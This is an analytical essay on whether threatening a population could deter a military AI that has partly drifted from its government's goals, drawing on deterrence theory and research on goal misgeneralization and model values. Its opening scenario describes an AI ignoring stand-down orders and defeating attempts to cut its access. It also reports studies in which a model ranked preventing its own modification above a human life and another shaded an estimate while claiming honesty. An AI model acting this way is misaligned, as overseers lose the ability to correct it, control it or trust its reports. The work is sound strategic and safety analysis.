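# Deterring a military AI by threatening the people it was built to protect

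## The situation and the ideas needed to understand it

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an action by making the action seem too harmful to its interests or too likely to fail. Governments mostly use it against other governments. But if a military AI stopped obeying its own government, a rival state might try to restrain the AI by threatening the people of the state that built it. The threat could work only if the AI still gave some weight to what happened to those people.

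Suppose an AI runs a country's air and missile forces. During a border crisis, it moves bombers and mobile launchers forward. The government does not want a war and orders the AI to stand down, but the AI ignores the order. Technicians try to cut its access to the forces and fail. The neighboring government sees the launchers move and hears the first government admit that it has lost control. It then warns the AI directly that it will strike the second-largest city in the AI's country if the AI's forces advance.

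The case is hypothetical. No government has announced that it put an AI in charge of forces on this scale or lost control of one, and nobody seems to have published a study of this particular threat. There is a long literature on coercion among humans and a much newer one on AI systems that depart from what their makers wanted. Combining the two requires inferences, some of which are weak.

A few terms help. The country that built the AI is the home state, and the country making the threat is the rival. Drift is the AI's departure from the home state's goals or orders. Drift need not be total: an AI can lose some of the values its makers intended and keep others, and the name for that condition is partial alignment. The AI in the case might have kept "protect the people of this country" and lost "under the direction of their government". The value it still places on the nation's people, territory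 or institutions is its remaining concern, and the people who benefit from that concern are the protected population. (Concern, here, is a claim about choices. The AI passes up some options because those people would die. Whether it feels anything makes no difference to the argument.)

### What a threat needs in order to work

The rival can discourage the advance in two broad ways. It can strengthen its air defences and disperse its forces so that an attack would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Or it can leave the attack feasible and threaten to do harm in return, which is deterrence by punishment. Striking the city would be purely punishment, because it would not bring down any bombers.

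The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this difference in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Schelling separates brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the other side wants, from the power to hurt, which works by changing what the other side chooses. Brute force works even on weeds and floods, but the power to hurt needs a victim with something to lose, and using it gains nothing directly. Schelling's examples include the American threat to destroy Soviet society in reply to a surprise attack. Killing a hundred million people would be useless for stopping the attack itself, especially if they died afterwards, so the threat is useful only if the attacker expects those deaths and holds back.

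The rival probably threatens the city rather than the AI's forces because it expects to lose the air war. Schelling points out that for most of history an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons and modern means of delivering them removed that step, so a rival that could not beat the AI's forces might still be able to destroy the city they defend.

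For the threat to restrain anyone, the harm must also be avoidable. Schelling's most important point for this case is that the power to hurt gives bargaining power only while its holder can still withhold the harm. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a strike on the city at 90 percent if it advances and 10 percent if it holds back. Holding back then makes the city much safer. Now suppose the rival has been so aggressive that the AI expects a strike at 90 percent either way. The city is in more danger than before, but that danger gives the AI no reason to hold back and may even give it a reason to hurry.

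The same reasoning applies to carrying the threat out. Once the rival has destroyed a city, it can no longer restrain anybody by threatening that city, so its leverage depends on the cities it could still destroy. Schelling interprets the atomic bombing of Hiroshima this way, saying its political target was the survivors in Tokyo, who could still expect more bombing.

So every deterrent threat contains a promise, usually unspoken, that if the target holds back, the side making the threat will too. This promise is called assurance, and it is easy to overlook because the threat is more conspicuous. In the opening case, a government would have to make this promise to an AI that it has every reason to want gone.

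Deterrence also differs from compellence, which is the use of a threat to make someone do something or stop something already under way. "Do not cross the border" is a deterrent demand, while "Return the bombers to base by midnight" is a compellent one. After making the first demand, the rival can simply wait, because the AI complies as long as it doesn't cross. The second demand needs a deadline, since otherwise the AI can defeat it by delaying, and it requires the AI to undo something it has already chosen to do. The rival in the case has issued a deterrent threat, but the launchers have already moved. If the rival wants them moved back, it is attempting compellence, whether or not it says so.

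Schelling adds that whoever makes the threat must know what the opponent values, and the opponent must know which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because the opponent must prefer giving way to suffering the harm. Much of this already holds for human leaders. They live in the country, as do their families and the people who keep them in office, so a rival can assume that they would rather keep their cities. Nobody could assume that about a drifted AI.

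### Three AIs, one threat

Take three AIs with the same aircraft and the same missiles, and let the rival threaten the same city each time.

An obedient AI advances because its government ordered it to. The rival's warning therefore matters to the government, which can weigh the possible loss of the city against what it hopes to gain and call off the advance. This is ordinary deterrence between states, with the AI as a very complex weapon.

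An indifferent AI has stopped obeying and gives no weight to the nation either, so threatening the nation would not deter it. Schelling made a similar point in a 1966 aside about traffic. Drivers who contest an intersection threaten each other with damage, each hoping that the other values car and limbs enough to give way. For that reason, he wrote, "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

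There is a complication, because the city might be useful to an indifferent AI. It may hold power stations, a port, or the factories that make spare parts. Schelling describes something similar in London in 1940. For the people under the bombs the raids were pure violence, while for Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency, which spoiled transport and made people late for work. An indifferent AI would see the loss of the city in roughly that light, as a drain on supplies. If the rival wants to hurt such an AI it would do better to threaten the data centres it runs on. (Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI projects, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe as a form of deterrence between states, likewise aim at machinery and are a separate subject.)

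The partially aligned AI ignores its government, so pressing the government achieves nothing. But the AI still has some concern for the people, so deaths in the city would count against advancing. This is the only case in which a threat to the people can affect the decision through the AI's own values. An obedient AI would leave the decision to the government, and an AI with no concern for the people would not weigh their deaths. The threat also makes the residents hostages for the conduct of a machine they do not control, and Schelling considered hostages the power to hurt in its purest form.

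In all three cases, the rival sees the same thing, which is bombers coming forward. A government might even falsely claim to have lost control of an AI that is following its orders, to escape blame. This gives the rival some reason to make the threat without knowing which AI it faces, since the threat would put pressure on a lying government as well as on an AI that still cares about the people it was built to protect. The threat would probably have no effect on an indifferent AI, and carrying it out would then kill the people of the city without affecting the advance.

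### Military AI in late 2026

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets and coordinate weapons in real time. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes such systems in the air, on land, at sea and in command, from drone swarms to software for planning battles. These systems differ from an AI with authority over a decisive share of a country's forces. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, is the best account of how such an AI could come about.

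Torges treats an army as a network. An order such as "take that island" enters at the top, and each level breaks it into smaller orders for the level below, until somebody steers a ship to a set of coordinates. The people at each level mostly obey, but they can question an order, delay carrying it out, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. This limited independence is why a single bad order or hacked position in the network cannot now misdirect a whole military.

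Automation removes the human check on military force from the bottom up. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones in place of human pilots, who could hesitate. The next step, already visible, is a drone mothership that receives a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and works out every manoeuvre of its swarm. In principle, this could continue until one human sits above a fully autonomous force, and whoever or whatever corrupted the top of the network would control all of it. Torges names three dangers: an outside hacker, an insider staging a coup, and a misaligned system that uses its position against the human government. The opening case is a version of the third, but supposes that the system is only partly misaligned. It doesn't require a fully autonomous force. On Torges's account, the risk grows as fewer points in the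 network control a decisive share of the force, so it rises well before the last human leaves the chain.

The United States is moving toward greater military use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for an "AI-first" military. Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that by early October Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI. Keating also reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software, enabled strikes on 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One of those strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, probably because the data in the system were out of date.

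The closest AI is publicly known to have come to setting off a clash between nuclear powers involved a chatbot, not an autonomous weapon. In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a false report had circulated in the US military that spring claiming a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), summarising the CNN story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like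 any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Even taken at face value, the story is about a chatbot that made a mistake and people with authority who trusted it. It isn't an example of drift, because the chatbot had no forces and disobeyed nobody. A person between the AI's conclusion and the boarding party prevented a worse outcome, and the opening case has no such person.

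Nuclear forces resemble the case less than drones do. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, while human operators still interpret the data and judge the threat. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It also notes that China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

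This is only partly reassuring. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support for nuclear forces, and that it is unclear what human control means if the humans rely on assessments that an AI wrote. Both accounts can be true, since a tool bought for ordinary intelligence work may well inform the same people who would decide on nuclear use. There is also little prospect of binding law. On December 4, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which had boycotted the conference, to keep their weapons under human control.

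So the opening case is some way off, but in good part because governments have so far chosen not to hand over the necessary authority, and they could change their minds quickly. Torges expects competition to push them that way, because once one side automates its command, the other may have to do the same. Torges also thinks commanders have strong reasons to adopt safeguards that protect their own control, such as cryptographic authentication of orders and containment, which limits how much of the force any single point in the network can reach. Good containment would change the case a great deal. If the drifted AI held only one air wing, the home government would still have the rest of its forces and might end up fighting the AI alongside the rival.

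## What a drifted AI might still value

The rival in the opening case picks a city because it assumes the AI still cares about the people living there. But "protect the nation" is a vague instruction, and an AI could keep one reading of it while losing the others. Cold War strategists faced a milder version of this problem when they argued over what Soviet leaders valued most. The weight *w* that the AI gives to the nation's losses matters only once it is clear what the AI would count as a loss.

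### Six readings of "the nation"

Nobody seems to have tested a military AI for these readings. The table just follows each one to its consequences.

| What the AI still values | Threats it would register | Threats it would ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens now alive | Killing or maiming them by any means | Wrecking an empty city; a bloodless change of government |
| The population as a number | Losses large enough to lower the total for long, including famine or mass flight abroad | Deaths that births or immigration would soon make good |
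| Territory | Seizing land or making it unusable | Killing residents while leaving the land usable and in national hands |
| The government | Killing its leaders or overthrowing it | Striking a provincial city, unless the government would fall as a result |
| The armed forces | Attacks on bases, aircraft and crews | Attacks on civilians whom the forces do not depend on |
| A measured stand-in, such as intact infrastructure | Anything that lowers the reading, even tampering with the sensors | Deaths that leave the reading unchanged, as in an epidemic |

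A threat to the second-largest city is suited to deterring an AI that values living citizens, but it might not deter one that values the government if the government sits somewhere else. An AI can disobey a government and still value its survival, much as a bodyguard may overrule a client who wants to walk into a crowd. Such an AI might refuse the president's order to stand down and still send fighters to escort the president's aircraft.

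A drifted AI might still value a measurable stand-in for the people it was built to protect. This is probably the easiest value to instill by accident, because training needs something a computer can score. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system does well on the stated measure but violates the point of the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on human feedback can reward a system for appearing to get the correct result instead of getting it. A military AI scored on working power stations and open roads might learn to care about those instead of the people who use them.

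The table leaves out a further distinction. An AI might keep a rule against killing its own citizens but give no weight to their deaths when someone else kills them. It would never bomb the city itself, but it could advance without breaking its rule, because the rival would be the one firing the missiles. The threat works only if the AI cares what happens to the citizens, whoever causes it.

### How training leaves the reading open

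An AI could end up with any of these values even if its makers rewarded it for exactly the right things. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how. Several different goals would all produce the rewarded behaviour in training, so the system would earn the same rewards with any of them and may learn any of them. Later it meets a situation where the goals call for different actions. If it still acts skilfully but pursues something its makers didn't intend, its goal has misgeneralized.

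The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run through levels full of enemies and obstacles until it reached a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

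A second game is closer to the military case. Shah and colleagues' agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. One version of the agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always worth having. The researchers then let it play for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept gathering shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and the fully mistaken one, which shows that drift can be partial even in a simple game.

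Suppose a military AI goes through thousands of simulated invasions. In nearly all of them, the residents, land, government and power grid survive or fall together, and the government always wants the invader stopped. A high score is then consistent with every row of the table. It is also consistent with both "defend the nation" and "defend the nation as its government directs". These two goals never conflict in the simulations, but they could conflict for the first time in a real crisis if the government orders a stand-down. This is one way the AI in the opening case could have come to ignore its government without a hacker or hidden plot.

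*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity and shows formally that training in an ambiguous environment may produce a misgeneralized goal. More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and the shield-gathering disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained on episodes of 100 steps. The makers of a military AI could therefore simulate wars in which the government sues for peace or the people leave the cities, but they would have to think of those cases beforehand.

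The AI's later behavior might not show which goal it learned. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that researchers cannot prove that the known examples involve a wrongly learned goal, and that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a failure of skill. If the AI advances and the rival destroys the city, observers may be unable to tell whether the AI placed no value on the residents or valued them highly but thought the rival was bluffing.

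### People as an end and people as a means

The indifferent AI from the earlier comparison might also look after the people who service its aircraft or make its parts, and for a while it could be mistaken for an AI that cares about them. But it has a reason to protect them only while it needs their work. If it has three months of spare parts in store and expects a one-week war, the people who make the parts are of no use to it in that war. Once machines can do the work, it permanently loses this reason to protect them.

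Language models already make choices that fit this pattern, at least in tests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared situations that made a good outcome more or less likely, and found that larger models tended to rate each situation by the outcomes it would probably lead to. The pattern did not hold when the researchers made the odds unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

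An AI can also come to value something for its own sake that was only a means to its goal in training. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless. By analogy, an AI that trained while it depended on human crews might go on protecting crews it no longer needs, though nobody could count on this.

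Three AIs could train on the same simulated wars and earn the same score, yet later act differently. In this example, all three defend a port of 400,000 people that has a power station and a repair works for military aircraft. In the simulations, any attack that killed many residents also damaged the power station and halted the repairs. One AI learned to keep the residents alive, another to keep the infrastructure readings high, and the third to keep aircraft repairs going. After training, the air force opened an automated repair works in the mountains.

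The rival now warns that it will destroy the port if the home state's forces advance. If they do, the AI that values residents could lose 400,000 of them, and the AI that values infrastructure could lose a power station and some docks. The AI that values repairs has the new works and would lose almost nothing. The first two might both hold back, and the rival could easily conclude that both care about the residents.

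If the home government then evacuates the port, the AI that values residents has much less reason to wait, but the power station is as exposed as before. If the rival instead threatens to use a nerve agent, which would kill the residents and leave the buildings standing, only the AI that values residents has a reason to hold back, because it is the only one of the three that treats the deaths themselves as a loss. A rival that had seen the infrastructure AI hold back once, and expected a threat against the people to work too, could end up killing a city's residents without deterring the AI.

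### How language models have rated lives

The three AIs are invented, and no one has published a test of what a military AI would protect. Researchers have, however, tested whose lives commercial language models prefer to save. *Utility Engineering*, from February 2025, is the main early study. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, gave them to 23 models in pairs, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly and in both orders because some models favor one letter when they are indifferent.

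They then gave each outcome an average score, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*, that best fitted the answers. Under this model, the probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The scores fitted large models better than small ones. Circular preferences, where a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and then *z* over *x*, turned up in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models.

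To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people and their country, then fitted a utility curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, for each country. The numbers of lives at which two countries' curves have equal utility give an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about ten American lives had the same value as one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although asking it directly might produce a denial of any such preference.

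GPT-4o is an American model, but it ranked Americans below people from some other countries. A rival that assumes a military AI favours the people of the country that built it could therefore be wrong. Unless the AI's makers trained it to put their own citizens first, and the training worked, the people it most wanted to protect might live somewhere else.

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of value. Going from one life to a million adds 13.8 times *a*, but going from one million to two million adds only 0.7 times *a*. If an AI weighed deaths in the same way, doubling the size of the threatened city would barely strengthen the threat. This is speculative, because the researchers fitted the curve to questionnaire answers, not to behavior in war.

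There is some reason to doubt the numbers. The question asks which state of the world is preferable, so a model may be comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding who dies. The model must also pick one option, so it can't answer that the lives are equal, although averaging its answers over both orders of the options partly corrects for this. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) raises doubts about a related kind of test, surveys of models' cultural values, and questions whether the results reflect the model or the test's design, and whether views on a few issues predict views on others.

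More recent tests don't fill the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions about countries are about which country's growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. The answers don't show whether the model would want to save a country's people, because it could distrust a government and still care about the people living under it.

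### A civilian model in a military role

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the question into other languages, added typing errors, changed the answer labels or buried it in pages of software code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a writing task that it could finish only by choosing between two outcomes. The task was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, the model got only the question.

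Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the job made a large difference. The broad order of the 50 outcomes held up well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61 percent of the outcomes, on average across the models, changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. (They define the rate as a ratio between two scores, so one can't simply multiply the ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives by 2.47.)

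One result suggests that threatening people may not reliably restrain an AI. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Weighing a single death while writing an essay is very different from weighing the loss of a city in a war, but the model's weights were the same in every context and only the task changed.

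Trhlik and colleagues did not test a military context. If an armed force put a civilian model in charge of air defence, the earlier test results would probably still predict the broad order of its values, with saving lives above receiving money. They would be a poor guide to how the model ranked one country's people against another's, or to how many deaths it would accept for a given gain.

The armed force would probably also retrain the model, but retraining might not erase what it had learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek a coloured shape in a maze and then retrained most of them to seek another. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The retrained agents still tended to favour features of the first target, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task. When the two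 targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and paid less attention to the second target's new features. Swapping the order of training could significantly change what an agent ended up valuing.

These were small networks pursuing crosses and diamonds, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, but it makes partial alignment more plausible. A civilian model that first learned to protect people everywhere and was then trained to defend one country might retain some of its earlier concern. The people it seeks to protect could then include the rival's citizens, which would give it a reason for restraint that the rival had done nothing to create.

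### Stated choices and conduct

It is unclear how well an AI's answers on a questionnaire would predict its actions under the rival's threat. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested how well stated preferences predict behavior in seven models. They first confirmed that the models ranked outcomes consistently, including lives saved in different countries. Then they gave each model writing tasks and promised that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

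The models could have done better, since the work they produced when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. So the null result is real, but it concerns effort. An AI facing a threat has to choose between advancing and holding back, which is more like the original pairwise choice than like writing a better essay.

There is also evidence that values affect what models do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them the answer would decide whether a good or a bad cause received a donation. In one run, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and kept revising downward until it reached 36 million, claiming throughout that it was being honest. In a smaller experiment, models put more effort into completing a money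 transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, though the tasks were very different. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small and that they tested nothing with high stakes.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring how models act by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences about kinds of work, such as a preference for avoiding tedious tasks, but these preferences don't show whom a model would protect.

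An AI's past behaviour may be a better guide to its values than its answers to questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes three models playing games in which their own gain could conflict with a partner's gain or with the environment. Preferences estimated from 15 choice tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from play in one game had some predictive value in the others. If that carries over to a military AI, the rival should care less about what the AI says it values than about what it did in earlier exercises and skirmishes, especially any in which saving civilians meant giving up a military gain. The home state probably holds those records, and it would have to decide whether to show a hostile neighbour which of its people the AI would back down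 to protect.

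## When a threat to the nation would restrain the AI

An AI could value the people of the threatened city for their own sake and still advance. It might care more about what it would gain by advancing than about the risk to them, or it might expect the rival to strike them whether or not it advances.

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the printed version of a 1959 lecture, describes coercion as a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept or punish. The model below includes only the victim's side of that game. Both the model and its numbers are invented to illustrate the opening case.

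### The AI's choice in numbers

Let *G* be what the AI expects to gain by advancing. Let *H* be the number of people at risk in the city, in millions, and let *w* be the weight the AI gives to each million deaths, in the same units as *G*. The AI thinks the rival will destroy the city with probability *q* if it advances and with probability *r* if it holds back. (How the AI would judge the rival's resolve is a large question in itself, and *q* takes the answer as given.) The AI's options are then worth:

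- holding back: −*wHr*
- advancing: *G* − *wHq*

So the AI does better by holding back only if

*wH*(*q* − *r*) > *G*.

The term *H*(*q* − *r*) is the number of extra deaths the AI expects if it advances. Suppose *G* is 10, the city has 5 million people, and the chance of a strike is 0.4 if the AI advances and 0.1 if it holds back. Advancing then raises expected deaths from half a million to 2 million. The AI holds back only if the extra 1.5 million deaths matter more to it than the gain of 10, which requires *w* to exceed 6.67. If *r*, the chance of a strike when the AI holds back, rises to 0.3, advancing adds only half a million expected deaths and *w* must exceed 20.

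| Chance of a strike if the AI advances (*q*) | Chance if it holds back (*r*) | Extra expected deaths from advancing | *w* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 million | 6.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 million | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 million | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none | no value is enough |
| 1 | 0 | 5 million | 2 |

The last row is the rival's best case, in which the AI is certain that the city will be destroyed if the AI advances and will survive otherwise. Even then, *w* must exceed 2. If the AI's concern is weaker than that, no threat against this city can restrain it, however believable.

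The rival could respond by threatening more people, but with *w* at 1 and the original probabilities, it would have to threaten more than 33 million. The less the AI cares, the more people the rival has to threaten, and the AI may find a threat on that scale harder to believe. The model also assumes that each extra million deaths counts as much as the last. If the AI's concern levelled off as the numbers grew, as it did in the language models' questionnaire answers, threatening more people would help the rival even less.

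The rival can also lower *G*, the AI's expected gain from the advance. If better air defences halved *G*, the threshold for *w* would fall from 6.67 to 3.33 without putting anyone else in danger.

### A rival likely to strike anyway

For an AI with *w* = 8, when *r* is 0.1, holding back is worth −4 and advancing is worth −6, so the AI holds back. When *r* is 0.3, holding back is worth −12 and advancing is still worth −6, so the AI advances. The assurance has failed, even though the AI finds the threat just as believable as before.

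Governments often seem to neglect this side of a threat. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), cites estimates that American threats succeed 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. Pauly argues that many targets defy believable threats because they expect punishment even if they comply. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors, though it never gave a full account of its past work. Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told advisers that the choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the model's terms, *q* and *r* were nearly equal.

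Libya shows that assurances can work, and why an AI might distrust them. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made threats against Libya more believable, but according to Pauly, Muammar Qaddafi asked for assurances instead of giving in. The United States and Britain spent a long time providing them, and Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme. An AI trained on human history would know that American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him eight years later.

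There is experimental evidence for the same effect. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had made further demands after the deal. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13 percent less willing to resist, and they found China's threat no less believable.

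Cebul and colleagues also varied which country was stronger in the region. A stronger China made the threat more believable and the promise of restraint less believable. The first effect was about twice as large, so people were less willing to resist overall, but they note that this could reverse where the threat is already believable. Suppose the rival in the opening case buys more missiles, and the AI raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 and *r* from 0.1 to 0.4. The gap between them shrinks, so *w* must now exceed 10, and the rival has less leverage than before. The survey respondents were members of the public, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about an AI, but the reasoning should apply to any target that compares its options.

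Carrying out a threat usually harms whoever made it, so the victim has reason to doubt it. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. The last is risky here because a government that seems irrational enough to destroy a city if the AI advances may seem willing to do so even if the AI holds back.

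The rival also has to address other reasons the AI might expect a strike. The rival probably wants the AI shut down as well as stopped at the border, so it might attack over that demand even if the AI never crosses. Another country might also attack, whatever the rival has promised. Pauly advises coercers to separate their demands and to show that they control potential spoilers. For instance, the rival could promise that the city is safe while the AI's forces stay on their own side of the border, even if the dispute over shutting the AI down continues, but the AI would still have to believe the promise.

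### An AI that advances to protect the nation

So far *G* has been something other than the lives of the home state's people, such as territory. But a military AI's main aim may be to defend those people, and it may be advancing because it thinks an invasion is coming. Suppose it expects the advance to save *S* million of them. Then *G* is *wS*, and the condition for holding back becomes

*H*(*q* − *r*) > *S*.

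The weight *w* has dropped out. With the original numbers, the AI holds back if it thinks the advance would save fewer than 1.5 million people, and otherwise it advances. An AI that cared twice as much about the nation would make the same choice, because doubling *w* doubles both sides of the comparison.

In practice, the AI might want both to save lives and to gain territory. If the territory is worth 10 to it and the advance would save 1 million people, the threat works only if *w* exceeds 20. If the advance would save 2 million, the threat fails at every value of *w*, and an AI that cares more about its people is more eager to advance. In that case, a rival would be wrong to feel reassured by finding that the AI cares a lot about its people.

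Making the threat could also raise *S*. A neighbour prepared to destroy a city of 5 million looks like a danger to the rest of the country too, so the AI may expect to save more people by defeating that neighbour, especially if it thinks it can destroy the missiles first.

This assumes that the AI aims to protect the same people the rival threatens. If the AI aims to defend a border province, and sees that the rival is threatening a city far from that province, the original formula applies again.

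### A rule against yielding

The AI might follow a fixed rule never to yield to threats instead of weighing its options. It would then advance whatever the values of *w*, *H*, *q* and *r*. Such a rule could be terrible for the residents, but a rival that is sure the AI will not yield has nothing to gain by threatening them and may never make the threat.

Suppose the rival never strikes without first making a threat, so an advance that meets no threat is worth the full 10. For the AI with *w* = 8, defying a threat leaves it 2 worse off than giving in (−6 instead of −4), but each threat the rule prevents leaves it 16 better off (10 instead of −6). The rule therefore benefits the AI if it cuts the chance of a threat to the city by more than one-eighth. The reduction must be larger for an AI that cares more about the residents. At *w* = 20, it must be more than half.

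The danger is that the rival doesn't know about the rule, doesn't believe in it, or has already committed itself. Better information does not necessarily solve this. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann's essay on when threats are feasible, describes two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might give up on seeing that the victim will refuse. But it is just as plausible that the threatener commits itself first and the victim, seeing this, gives in. Baumann also reports an argument that being better at prediction can be a disadvantage. If the AI can predict the rival perfectly but the rival can't predict the AI, only the rival's commitments are visible to the other side.

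Human governments have adopted such rules, with mixed success. According to Baumann, the major Western powers promised through the G8 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain kept the promise.

Whether a threat restrains the AI also depends on what the rule counts as a threat. Baumann distinguishes extortion, which threatens to make the victim worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it hands something over, from retaliation, which answers an uncooperative or harmful act. Threatening to burn the city if the AI's forces cross the border is closer to retaliation, while threatening to burn it unless the AI surrenders a province would be extortion. An AI could sensibly refuse to give up the province and still hold back at the border, but a crudely trained rule might not distinguish the two cases.

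An AI with the opposite rule, never to take any step that might lead to civilian deaths, would give in to every threat against civilians, including the one behind the demand for the province. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that others can exploit an agent committed to an inflexible cooperative policy. The same paper warns that the ability to make binding commitments, which could help AI agents trust each other, might also make their threats believable and encourage brinkmanship.

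### Killing hostages uses up the leverage

A rival whose threat is defied may be tempted to destroy part of the city and threaten to continue, but every death leaves it with fewer people to threaten. In a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, excerpted by the blog Isegoria in 2026, Schelling connects this point with the "no-cities" strategy that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara outlined in June 1962. That strategy treated living enemy cities as hostages.

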